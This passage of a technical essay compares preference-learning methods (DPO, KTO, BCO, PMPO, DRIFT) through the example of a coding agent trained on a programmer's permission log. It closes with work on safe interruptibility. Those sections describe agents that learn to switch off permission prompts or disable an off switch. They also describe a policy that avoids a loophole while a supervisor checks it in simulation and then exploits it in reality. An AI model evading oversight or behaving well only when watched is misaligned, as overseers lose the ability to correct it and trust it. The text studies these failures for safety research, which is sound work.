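This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. It needs pairs of responses, whereas related methods such as KTO learn from single approvals and rejections.

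The loss depends only on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. Suppose the preferred response starts at a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one at 0.10, and training lowers them to 0.10 and 0.01. The preferred response goes from twice to ten times as likely as the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, even though the preferred response is half as likely as before and 0.19 of probability has moved to responses that nobody compared.

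DPO's updates also shrink slowly. Their strength is β(1 − σ(m)), where *m* is the difference inside the loss, and it starts at half of β. With β = 0.1, it drops to a tenth of β only after the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have grown more than 3 billion times. Training can produce that much growth for responses of several hundred tokens, and by then the rejected response is usually very unlikely.

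In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. The fall is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as the same answer with a space in front of it, but they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones.

Displacement can't happen in the three-answer example, because each answer there has its own score. A DPO step raises the preferred answer's score, lowers the rejected one's and leaves the third alone, so the preferred answer always becomes more likely. A language model instead computes a vector *h* from the prompt and scores each token by taking the product of *h* and that token's own vector. Changing *h* to separate two tokens also changes the score of every other token.

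A simplified model with one dimension, which measures agreement, shows how this can go wrong. "Yes" is at +1, "no" at −1 and "never" at −1.5. Training the model to favour "no" over "never" moves *h* in the direction of the difference, −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, which is towards agreement. If *h* moves by 2, the scores change by +2 for "yes", −2 for "no" and −3 for "never". Starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15 become 0.76, 0.22 and 0.02. The probability of "no" relative to "never" has risen, as intended, but "yes" is now the most likely answer.

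Razin and colleagues observed the same outcome in real models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never". When the two answers had opposite meanings, the preferred one still lost probability, but mostly to other spellings of the same word.

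### How training to refuse led to fewer refusals

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make it refuse more of them. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and chose the preferred one without human judges. Another model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

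After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Safety training often makes models more cautious but somewhat less helpful, yet nothing in this training rewarded helpfulness.

Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training then penalised one refusal to favour another, much as it had penalised "Never" to favour "No". A developer who trains an agent on pairs of similar commands could get the same result. If the agent proposes two careful commands for saving the user's work and the programmer slightly prefers one, DPO lowers the probability of the other, and perhaps of both.

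### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's internal vectors. Let H⁺ be the sum of the vectors that the model computes at each position of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

The first term measures how much the two responses overlap as the model represents them, and the second measures how much the preferred response overlaps with itself. If H⁺ · H⁺ is 10, a rejected response with an overlap of 9 gives a score of −1, and one with an overlap of 2 gives −8. The higher score, −1, predicts more displacement.

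They tested the prediction on general preference data by training on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on higher-scoring groups reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring groups increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement, so comparing the text isn't enough to find the risky pairs.

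Long rejected responses tend to get high scores because their sums contain more terms. For the refusal experiment, the researchers therefore adjusted the score for length and kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to score lower than pairs with two responses of the same type. Training on the filtered data raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again.

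The main alternative is to add a supervised term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y⁺ ∣ s).

The extra term, weighted by λ, rewards the preferred response directly, regardless of the gap. The term also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised refusals further.

Filtering discards at least 85% of the data, while the supervised term keeps all of it. A developer with 30 pairs from a permission log would have only one or two left at the 5% setting. The supervised term is more practical there, and the developer can still use the score to find pairs that deserve a closer look. A third option is to use better data. Razin and colleagues found no displacement when they trained on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models.

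### Which rejected answers teach the most

The evidence on similar pairs seems to conflict with another finding, that models learn most from wrong answers that are nearly right. Hamdan and Yuret tested this on multiple-choice school science questions, using three kinds of wrong answer: a wrong option for the same question, an option from a different question, and unrelated text such as "is playing the piano". Wrong options for the same question helped most, raising accuracy to 81%, compared with 66% for a model trained on right answers alone. Even the unrelated text raised it to about 70%.

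Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that so few wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, and instead helped it use what it already knew.

However, their method never lowers a probability. It trains a second copy of the model to imitate wrong answers, and ranks each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. This displaces no probability, but the method can't easily generate text. The result shows that near misses carry useful information, but not that penalising them is safe.

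In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested near misses, solutions that read well but reach a wrong answer, as the rejected half of DPO pairs. They trained one model to write such solutions to mathematics problems, then used them to train three other models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 2.03%, but averaging the seven benchmark scores it lists for each model gives smaller gains of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

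DPO made all three models worse, by 0.6 to 4.4 points, when the rejected responses were ordinary wrong answers that the researchers had sampled. Many of those answers contained obvious logical errors. The near misses more often applied a wrong fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument, and a reward model scored them almost as highly as correct solutions.

That fits the squeezing effect, since a model that has already learned to avoid crude errors gains little from further penalties on them. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, traces the effect to such "easy negatives". DPO makes a smaller update when a pair is already well separated, but the rejected response often still dominates that update.

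The two findings are compatible if they concern different kinds of similarity. In most of the harmful pairs in the refusal experiment, both responses had the same verdict, so the difference between the responses had little to do with refusing. The near misses of Di and colleagues look like correct solutions but are always wrong. A useful rejected response is therefore one that the model might produce and that differs from the preferred response in the quality being judged. "Reset the code" paired with "save the changes, then reset the code" meets both conditions, although the two commands share most of their words and might still get a high CHES score. The benchmark results of Di and colleagues don't show whether the correct solutions gained or lost probability.

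### Weighting the two signals

If rewards narrow a model's range of answers and penalties preserve it, a developer might look for the best ratio between the two. Two papers from 2026 describe methods that adjust this ratio during training while tracking the policy's entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many options and low when it is concentrated on a few. Penalising the 0.6 answer in the first example raises entropy from 0.90 to 0.98, while penalising the 0.01 answer in the second lowers it from 0.65 to 0.54. When a model samples its own answers, most of its mistakes are ones it gave high probability, so penalties on fresh data usually raise entropy.

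*EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, used open-ended medical questions. The reward combined a format check, overlap with a reference answer, a relevance score and a language model's judgment. An answer counted as negative if its reward was below the average of four answers to the same question. A good answer could therefore count as negative because the other three were better, which is very different from a person rejecting it.

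Giving negative answers five times the weight of positive ones worked best on a set of urology questions, but not on either reported measure for a second set of medical questions. Results also depended on the measure. Training on negative answers alone did well on overlap with the reference, but a language model judging the second set scored it at 0.54, compared with 0.78 for training on positive answers alone.

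Zeng and colleagues then let the positive weight follow the entropy:

w⁺ = 0.2 × (current entropy / initial entropy),

with limits of 0 and 2, and a negative weight fixed at 1. On the urology questions their method had the highest average of the automatic scores, but only by 0.664 to 0.662 over training on negative answers alone.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, studied the question at Meta with larger models, mainly on programming problems that a program checked. They recommend starting with equal total weight on successes and failures, and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses. Their rule, FADE, divides each negative update by

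δ = 1 + current entropy − target entropy,

kept between 0.3 and 1. The target is about half the initial entropy. On a benchmark of competitive programming, FADE did better than the best fixed weights at every number of tries.

| | EAPO | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of failures relative to successes at the start | 5 times | Equal |
| At half the initial entropy | 10 times | Still about equal |
| At very low entropy | No upper limit | At most 3.3 times |
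| When entropy rises above its initial value | Gives successes more weight | Stays equal |

Both papers find that no fixed ratio suits the whole of training, and both move weight towards failures as entropy falls, but they differ on the best starting ratio. The tasks and models differ, so neither result refutes the other, but the evidence for FADE is stronger. Its gains are larger and it was tested on models of up to 32 billion parameters, while EAPO's advantage could be due to chance. Decugis and colleagues also found that the larger model needed less extra weight on failures than the smaller one.

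Zeng and colleagues treat entropy as a measure of how widely a model explores, but Decugis and colleagues found that runs with higher entropy tended to produce less varied solutions. They attribute part of the entropy to a side effect of Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into parameter changes. Adam rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so even very small gradients can produce steps of ordinary size. When failures outweigh successes, every token that the model never uses gets a tiny upward push, and Adam enlarges it. Probability then moves to implausible tokens, whereas the plain softmax calculation sends it mostly to plausible ones. This may be why long training on wrong answers alone went badly for Zhu and colleagues.

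The choice of problems did improve variety. An update that compares successes with failures on the same problem is strongest when the model succeeds half the time, so problems of middling difficulty have the most influence on GRPO-style training. Decugis and colleagues got the best results at 100 tries by shifting the emphasis to problems the model solved 25% to 40% of the time. FADE includes this adjustment, so its results can't be attributed entirely to how it weights failures.

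A developer can't apply either method directly to a permission log, because both compare several answers to the same prompt and the log has one decision per situation. The developer can still choose an overall weight, but a ratio copied from training on maths problems would have a different effect. Weighting right answers at 0.1 makes the failures dominate when a model gets half its problems wrong. In the log, 970 approvals at that weight still count for 97, against 30 for the rejections. To make the totals equal, each approval needs a weight of about 0.03, which is what subtracting the log's average reward produces. With a stored log, however, the squeezing effect becomes more likely as the agent learns to avoid the 30 rejected commands, because training keeps penalising them at full strength.

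## Training directly on unpaired approvals and rejections

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, and logs rarely contain them. The programmer in the running example sees one command and approves or rejects it. In 88,920 ChatGPT conversations, *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found only 491 cases where a user disliked a reply and then liked the revised one.

Several methods train the policy directly on single decisions, without first fitting a reward model. DPO compares each response with a second one. These methods have no second response, so they usually use a reference point, a number above which a response counts as better than expected. The reference point serves much the same purpose as the baseline in the policy-gradient update.

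### How KTO works

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method based on prospect theory. According to that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they become less sensitive to further changes as they move away from it.

KTO starts by computing an implied reward, which measures how much more likely training has made an output:

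r(s, a) = log[ π(a ∣ s) / π_ref(a ∣ s) ].

Every output has an implied reward of zero before training. If training raises the test run's probability from 0.60 to 0.75, its implied reward becomes log 1.25 = 0.22.

The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the policy's own outputs, which equals the KL divergence between the policy and its frozen copy. Suppose the probability of the agent's only alternative to the test run has fallen from 0.40 to 0.25, which gives that alternative an implied reward of −0.47. Then z₀ is 0.75 × 0.22 + 0.25 × (−0.47), or about 0.05, and the test run's implied reward is 0.17 above it.

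Sampling enough outputs to compute this average would be slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a batch with an output written for a different prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use the correctly matched outputs because people often chose them as especially good or bad examples, so their implied rewards are unusually large.

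KTO then passes the distance from the reference point through an S-shaped curve. It maximises the average of

- λ_D · σ( β(r − z₀) ) for desirable outputs, here the approved ones
- λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − r) ) for undesirable outputs, here the rejected ones.

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. The strength of each update is λβσ(1 − σ), which peaks at the reference point and shrinks on either side of it. Once the agent has stopped proposing a rejected command, KTO's updates against it weaken, whereas those from a plain penalty stay at full strength.

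How soon the push fades depends on β. With a reference point of zero and the default β of 0.1, the push halves once a rejected command has become about 45 million times less likely. With a β of 0.5, it halves once the command is 34 times less likely. The probability of a reply of several hundred tokens can change by a factor of millions fairly easily, but the probability of a one-line command can't, so training on a permission log may require a β above the default.

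Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, not people, scored the responses.

| Version | GSM8K (mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
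| KTO with curves that flatten on one side only | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with straight lines instead of curves | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The straight-line version gives every example equal weight throughout training, much like training repeatedly on a stored log with rewards of +1 and −1. Its collapse on the reasoning test suggests that training on the permission log this way would be risky.

Because of this fading, KTO also largely ignores an approval if training has made the approved response very unlikely. Such an approval may have been a mistake, so this protects against scattered misclicks, although KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. It doesn't protect against systematic carelessness. When people approve most of the dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's study, the mistaken approvals form the consistent pattern, and KTO may ignore the correct rejections instead.

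### Weighting 970 approvals against 30 rejections

With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5.

At the default weights, the ratio for the running log is 970 / 30 = 32.3, far above the range. If λ_D stays at 1, λ_U must be between 21.6 and 32.3, so one rejection counts as much as 22 to 32 approvals.

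These weights also set a threshold. At the start of training, a command that programmers approve with probability *p* receives a net push proportional to pλ_D − (1 − p)λ_U. The push is upward only if

p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U),

which is the threshold rule for rewards and penalties again. For the log, the recommended weights put it between 95.6% and 97%. Equal totals always put the threshold at the log's own approval rate.

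The recommended range came from experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect it favours desirable examples because good answers raise scores on most benchmarks more than bad answers lower them. When avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output, they suggest giving undesirable examples the larger total weight. In the log, that requires a λ_U above 32.3, and a λ_U of 60 would put the threshold at 98.4%.

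The paper reports no test of this suggestion on a harm-avoidance task, and following it may lower performance. On UltraFeedback, with equal numbers of both labels, halving λ_D cut the reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5. Raising λ_D to 1.33, inside the recommended range, also lowered the score, to 45.4. The range is a starting point for tuning, and the best setting may lie outside it.

The best-known evidence for the weighting comes from the opposite imbalance, where approvals are scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues split public preference pairs into single labels and discarded 90% of the desirable examples at random, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones. They then trained Llama-7B with λ_U set to 1 and λ_D to 13.33. With GPT-4 as the judge, it still did better than the same model trained with DPO. However, DPO was a weak baseline, because they had found that it and the other methods they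 compared added almost nothing to ordinary supervised training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

That experiment made approvals scarce, but in permission logs rejections are scarce. The result may not carry over, because only approvals give the model something to imitate. A tenth of a large public dataset is also much more than 30 examples.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. They varied the balance of desirable and undesirable examples in both directions and found that losing desirable examples hurt more. This is mildly encouraging for a log with few rejections. However, another language model judged the answers on overall quality, and a model could win most such comparisons while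 still making the rare, destructive mistake that led to the rejections.

### BCO's midpoint

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the policy itself as a classifier. Their method, BCO, takes the implied reward multiplied by β as the log-odds of approval and applies the cross-entropy loss. Its reference point is halfway between the two groups:

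δ = ½ (average reward of approved outputs + average reward of rejected outputs).

If approvals average 3 and rejections average 1, δ is 2. A plain average over the running log would be 2.94, close to the approvals' average, because approvals make up 97% of the data.

Jung and colleagues chose the midpoint because it brings the loss closer to DPO's. They prove that the cross-entropy loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same data, so reducing it also lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss. The gap between the two grows with

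e^−(r⁺ − δ) + e^(r⁻ − δ),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of an approved and a rejected output. With rewards of 3 and 1, this sum is 2.77 when δ is zero and 0.74 when δ is 2.

Because BCO uses the midpoint, its loss, like DPO's, can stay the same while approved outputs become less likely. This happens if both averages fall by 4, for example, because δ also falls by 4. KTO's reference point can't fall below zero, so the same change would raise its loss on approved outputs. A developer using BCO should therefore track the probability of approved commands separately.

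BCO also corrects for approvals and rejections that come from different kinds of prompts. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, most approvals will concern writing and most rejections coding, and training may simply make the model worse at coding. BCO trains a small classifier to estimate how typical each prompt is of the approved data, and weights each rejection by

(share of approvals with such a prompt) / (share of rejections with such a prompt).

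This correction could backfire on a permission log. Suppose file clean-up accounts for 5% of approvals and 50% of rejections, and test fixing accounts for 50% of approvals and 10% of rejections. A rejection during clean-up then gets a weight of 0.1 and a rejection during test fixing gets 5, even though the clean-up rejections may be the ones that prevent lost files. The published formula also assumes that the classifier is trained on equal numbers of approvals and rejections. With 970 approvals and 30 rejections, every weight comes out 32.3 times too high unless the developer corrects for the imbalance.

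Jung and colleagues imitated real ratings by counting UltraFeedback responses with the top helpfulness score as approved and the rest as rejected. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with GPT-3.5's. A small model trained with plain cross-entropy won 12.2% of the comparisons. Adding the midpoint raised this to 13.8%, and adding the prompt correction as well raised it to 16.2%. In a separate test where one task supplied most of the rejections, KTO made the model worse at that task than it was before training, while BCO made it better.

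KTO also did worse than DPO in one of Jung and colleagues' comparisons on paired data, contrary to what Ethayarajh and colleagues had found. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues used the same rate for every method, but Ethayarajh and colleagues advise training KTO at 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO.

### Learning from rejections alone with PMPO

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, dispense with a reference point for labelled data. Their method, PMPO, keeps the policy near a frozen copy and maximises

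α · (average log π of approved outputs) − (1 − α) · (average log π of rejected outputs) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The class weight α is 1 when training only on approvals and 0 when training only on rejections. Because the first two terms are averages, 970 approvals don't outweigh 30 rejections just because there are more of them. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest starting with α at 0.5 if both kinds of feedback are equally reliable.

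Training on approvals alone needs no anchor, because the policy learns to imitate the approved outputs and the objective stops improving once its probabilities match their frequencies. Training on rejections alone has no such limit, because the logarithm of a probability can decrease without bound. The rejection term also doesn't specify which outputs should become more likely.

The KL term supplies both the limit and the destination. Abdolmaleki and colleagues define the ideal policy as the frozen one with its failures removed, proportional to

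π_ref(a ∣ s) · (1 − P(rejected ∣ s, a)).

Imitating this target means imitating the frozen policy and subtracting its rejected outputs. The KL term accounts for the imitation of the frozen policy, so that term follows from the derivation.

Suppose programmers always reject the hard reset from the earlier example and have never seen its three alternatives. With α = 0, the result depends on β:

| β | Hard reset | Set changes aside | Save changes | Delete folder |
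|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Below 2 | Pushed down without limit | – | – | – |

The anchor keeps the ratios among the other commands the same, so deleting the folder gains probability too. The anchor prevents a collapse, but it gives no way to identify a bad command that nobody has rejected.

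In the derivation, the right β is 1 divided by the share of outputs that people reject. Abdolmaleki and colleagues usually labelled half of the outputs as rejected, which gives a β of 2, the value they used for learning from rejections alone. If people rejected 3% of outputs, as in the running log, β would be about 33.

Their experiments on simulated movement tasks support the need for an anchor. The policy learned from rejections alone when β was above 1, but could quickly collapse without the KL term. The rejections came from a learned value function, not a person.

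A simulated robot-stacking task resembles a permission log more closely, because each situation had one action and one label, although the labels again came from a value function. Imitating all 140,000 recorded episodes earned a reward of 24, and training only on the accepted actions from the first 40,000 earned 27. Imitating all the episodes while also training on the rejected actions from those 40,000 earned 77, and adding the accepted actions raised the reward to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they constructed the data to make the effect strong.

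They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, with a reward model fitted to human preferences. Training on both kinds of feedback was faster than training on either alone and competitive with DPO. This approach was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Partway through training, Gemma began to do worse in GPT-4's comparisons while it kept optimising the reward.

### DRIFT and abundant complaints

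Chat logs can contain more negative feedback than positive, the opposite of permission logs. A programmer has to approve a command before it runs. A satisfied chat user can leave without replying, but a dissatisfied one has a reason to write again. In the conversations that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-4 labelled about 12% as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied.

DRIFT turns each user complaint into a DPO pair. The reply the user complained about is the rejected response. The preferred response is a new reply from the current model, prompted with the complaint and an instruction to improve. After each round of training, the updated model generates new preferred responses.

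Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two methods that also use the model's own replies. SPIN pairs a real satisfying reply, treated as the better one, with a reply the model has written. In iterative DPO, the model writes both replies. The table gives scores on WildBench, a set of difficult real requests, after two rounds with about 4,000 examples each.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
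|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 |

Wang and colleagues think SPIN's performance declined because its fixed set of satisfying replies became outdated. Another possible reason is that those replies came from ChatGPT, so SPIN trained the Qwen models to prefer another model's answers to their own.

DRIFT trains a model to prefer a newly generated reply over one the user disliked, though nobody has approved the new reply. This works only if the new reply is usually better, which is plausible when the model has just read the user's complaint. The risk is greater with a coding agent. If a user rejects a hard reset, the agent might propose deleting the folder instead, and DRIFT would train it to prefer the deletion. A developer could have a person check each replacement first, but that would use up the human effort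 that DRIFT is meant to save.

### Other people's writing as a rejection

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used binary-feedback methods to make a model write like a particular user. It treated that user's past writing as approved and other users' writing as rejected, although nobody had actually rejected it.

Labelling other people's headlines and reviews as rejections introduces a predictable error. These texts also contain much that the target user would write, so penalising them also penalises ordinary competent writing. On all five writing tasks, KTO and BCO matched fewer of the user's actual words than plain supervised training did, and BCO matched more than KTO.

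Ma and colleagues' own method, C-BPO, estimates the overlap α between the users and replaces the average penalty loss on other people's writing with

(loss on others' writing − α · loss on the user's own writing) / (1 − α).

The subtraction removes the part of the penalty that falls on shared habits, and a floor at zero prevents overcorrection. On all five tasks, C-BPO had a higher word-overlap score than every other method, including one based on DPO. For scholarly titles, it scored 0.539, compared with 0.519 for the DPO-based method, 0.510 for supervised training, 0.507 for BCO and 0.491 for KTO.

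A permission log has a similar problem, since most rejected commands may be safe. If only 4.5% of rejections concern dangerous commands, as in one of the earlier Bayes calculations, α is 0.955 and the formula multiplies the remaining signal by 22. In a log with 30 rejections, that signal would come from one or two commands.

Another of their findings is easier to apply: keeping a separate running average for each kind of example made training more stable when other users' examples outnumbered the target user's by 1.5 to 1. Without separate averages, the reference point that BCO estimates from each batch can drift towards the more common kind. Separate averages matter even more for the running log, because 38% of random batches of 32 decisions would contain no rejection.

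### Choosing a method

The table starts from the data a developer has. "Untested" refers to the comparisons reported in these studies.

| Data | Method to try first | Main support | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with consistent judgments | DPO | Theoretical analysis by Ethayarajh and colleagues | PMPO against KTO or BCO |
| Pairs with noisy or contradictory judgments | KTO | The same analysis, and experiments on public datasets | PMPO against KTO or BCO |
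| Single labels, few approvals | KTO, with approvals weighted up | The Llama-7B test at 1 to 10 | BCO or PMPO at that imbalance |
| Approvals and rejections from different kinds of prompts | BCO | Simulated ratings by Jung and colleagues | PMPO; DRIFT |
| Rejections only, with the starting model available | PMPO | Simulated control tasks and Gemma 2B | KTO or BCO on the same data |
| Many complaints, and new replies that are usually better | DRIFT | WildBench results by Wang and colleagues | KTO, BCO or PMPO on the same complaints |
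| Single labels, few rejections | KTO or BCO, with rejections weighted up | Indirect: Jindal and colleagues on a diffusion model | Any of these methods on human rejections at 32 to 1 |

The permission log falls in the last row, where the evidence is weakest. KTO is the simpler starting point, because BCO's prompt correction could reduce the weight of the rejections that matter most. The developer should put at least one rejection in every batch, adjust the class weights for that sampling to avoid counting the rejections twice, and try a β above 0.1. PMPO is a reasonable alternative if the old agent is still available as the anchor.

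A log of this size can't be used to determine which method is best, because a test set drawn from it would contain too few rejections. The developer would need to pool logs from many programmers before comparing methods, and record who made each decision so that one unusually strict programmer doesn't supply most of the rejections.

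## Updating a value function when a person blocks or replaces an action

KTO and similar methods treat each decision separately. On a long task, however, a rejection also changes what happens next. The command doesn't run, the programmer may run a different one, and the task continues from there. An algorithm that learns a value function has to credit the later rewards to some action, but the action the agent chose is not the one that took place.

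### The Q-learning and Sarsa updates

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms for learning action values, Q(s, a). Both move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ target − Q(s, a) ].

Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the targets are

- r + max Q(s′, a′) for Q-learning, where the maximum runs over every possible next action a′
- r + Q(s′, a′) for Sarsa, where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

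Suppose installing a package earns a reward of 1. The best command after that is worth 5, but the agent picks one worth 2. Q-learning's target is 1 + 5 = 6, and Sarsa's is 1 + 2 = 3. Q-learning is called off-policy because it assumes the best next action whatever the agent does, while Sarsa is called on-policy because it uses the action the agent picks.

### Which action goes in the log

Suppose a coding agent can finish a task by a shortcut worth 10 or a long route worth 6. The programmer blocks the shortcut half the time, and a block ends the task with a reward of 0.

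If the log records the action carried out, a blocked attempt at the shortcut is logged as "stop", with a reward of 0. The shortcut's estimated value is updated only when the shortcut goes through and earns 10, so it stays at 10. The agent keeps trying the shortcut and earns 5 per task on average, less than it would earn by taking the long route.

If the log records the action the agent chose, the shortcut earns 10 half the time and 0 the other half. Its value falls to about 5, and the agent takes the long route.

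When the agent can affect its supervision, recording its choices can teach it to remove that supervision, though recording them seems better otherwise. Suppose that one step earlier the agent can switch off the permission prompts, which reduces its total reward by 1. The shortcut then always works, so switching the prompts off is worth 9. An agent trained by Q-learning on its choices values the supervised task at 6, so it learns to switch the prompts off. If it is trained on the actions carried out instead, it values the supervised task at 10 and gains nothing by switching them off.

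Recording only the actions that were carried out also brings back the selective-labels problem. If the programmer blocks every hard reset, none enters the log, and the agent's estimate of a hard reset's value stays where it started. An agent that starts with a high estimate will keep proposing hard resets.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) wanted agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. In their example, an operator presses a "big red button" to stop a robot that is doing something harmful. If the robot expects to lose reward when it is stopped, it may learn to keep the operator away from the button.

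*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition. An interruption replaces the agent's policy π with a fixed safe policy:

INT(π) = π_safe with probability I · θₜ, and π otherwise.

*I* marks the situations that call for an interruption, and θₜ is the chance that an interruption takes effect at time *t*. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would earn the most reward without further interruptions. For this, θₜ must stay below 1 so that the agent sometimes sees the result of its own choice, but it should rise towards 1 so that interruptions eventually almost always work. A programmer who has blocked every hard reset from the first day has kept θₜ at 1, so the agent has never seen the result of a reset.

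Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, provided it keeps exploring every action, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. A simulated robot has to cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 per step, for up to 100 steps. An interrupted run therefore ends at −100, and crossing the square averages −25 at best. The robot can avoid the risk by taking a slightly longer path over a button that disables the interruption. It maximises its reward by pressing the button, which the designers don't want it to do.

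Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between the algorithms to whether they were on-policy or off-policy. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning would ignore interruptions, while on-policy methods such as Sarsa would not unless modified.

### What decides how an algorithm responds

Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this division doesn't predict the response. They extended the usual model of a task with a function, P_A(a ∣ π, s), which gives the probability that action *a* is carried out in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a block, an override, a safety filter or a damaged motor.

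When a person can override the agent's actions, Sarsa can work in two ways. "Empirical" Sarsa updates its values using the next action that was carried out, while "virtual" Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if a person replaced it. Both are on-policy, but virtual Sarsa learns the same values as Q-learning and ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa ignores overrides of the current action but accounts for overrides of later ones. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, account for both.

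The table applies these methods to the shortcut example.

| Method | Action in the log | Choice with prompts on | Value of the task with prompts on | Pays 1 to switch prompts off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Carried out | Shortcut | 10 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Carried out | Shortcut | 10 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Carried out | Shortcut | 5 | Yes |
| Q-learning | Chosen | Long route | 6 | Yes |
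| Evolution strategies | Neither, only total reward | Long route | 6 | Yes |

Every method that learns to take the long route also learns to switch off the prompts. Langlois and Everitt found a similar trade-off with two of the gridworlds. In one, the robot could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Robots trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but did not disable the switch. Those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies did the opposite.

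An agent can also avoid an override by behaving well only when it is checked. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agent could do a task in reality or in a simulation, and both contained a loophole that paid extra. Before letting it act in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the real task if the policy used the loophole there. Evolution strategies found a policy that avoided the loophole in the simulation but used it in reality. This policy earned 2.7 per episode on average, compared with 1.8 for doing the task without the loophole. Q-learning used the loophole everywhere, was caught whenever it chose reality, and averaged −2.6. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's result may be preferable despite the low reward, because it shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

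The environments are tiny, and the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate number for each situation and action. Coding agents are mostly trained with policy gradients, which Leike and colleagues list alongside Sarsa as not safely interruptible. When PPO fits its value function to what happened after a programmer stepped in, the function includes the effects of future overrides, as empirical Sarsa's does. A developer therefore shouldn't expect such an agent to be indifferent to supervision.

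### Learning from a correction without learning to prevent it

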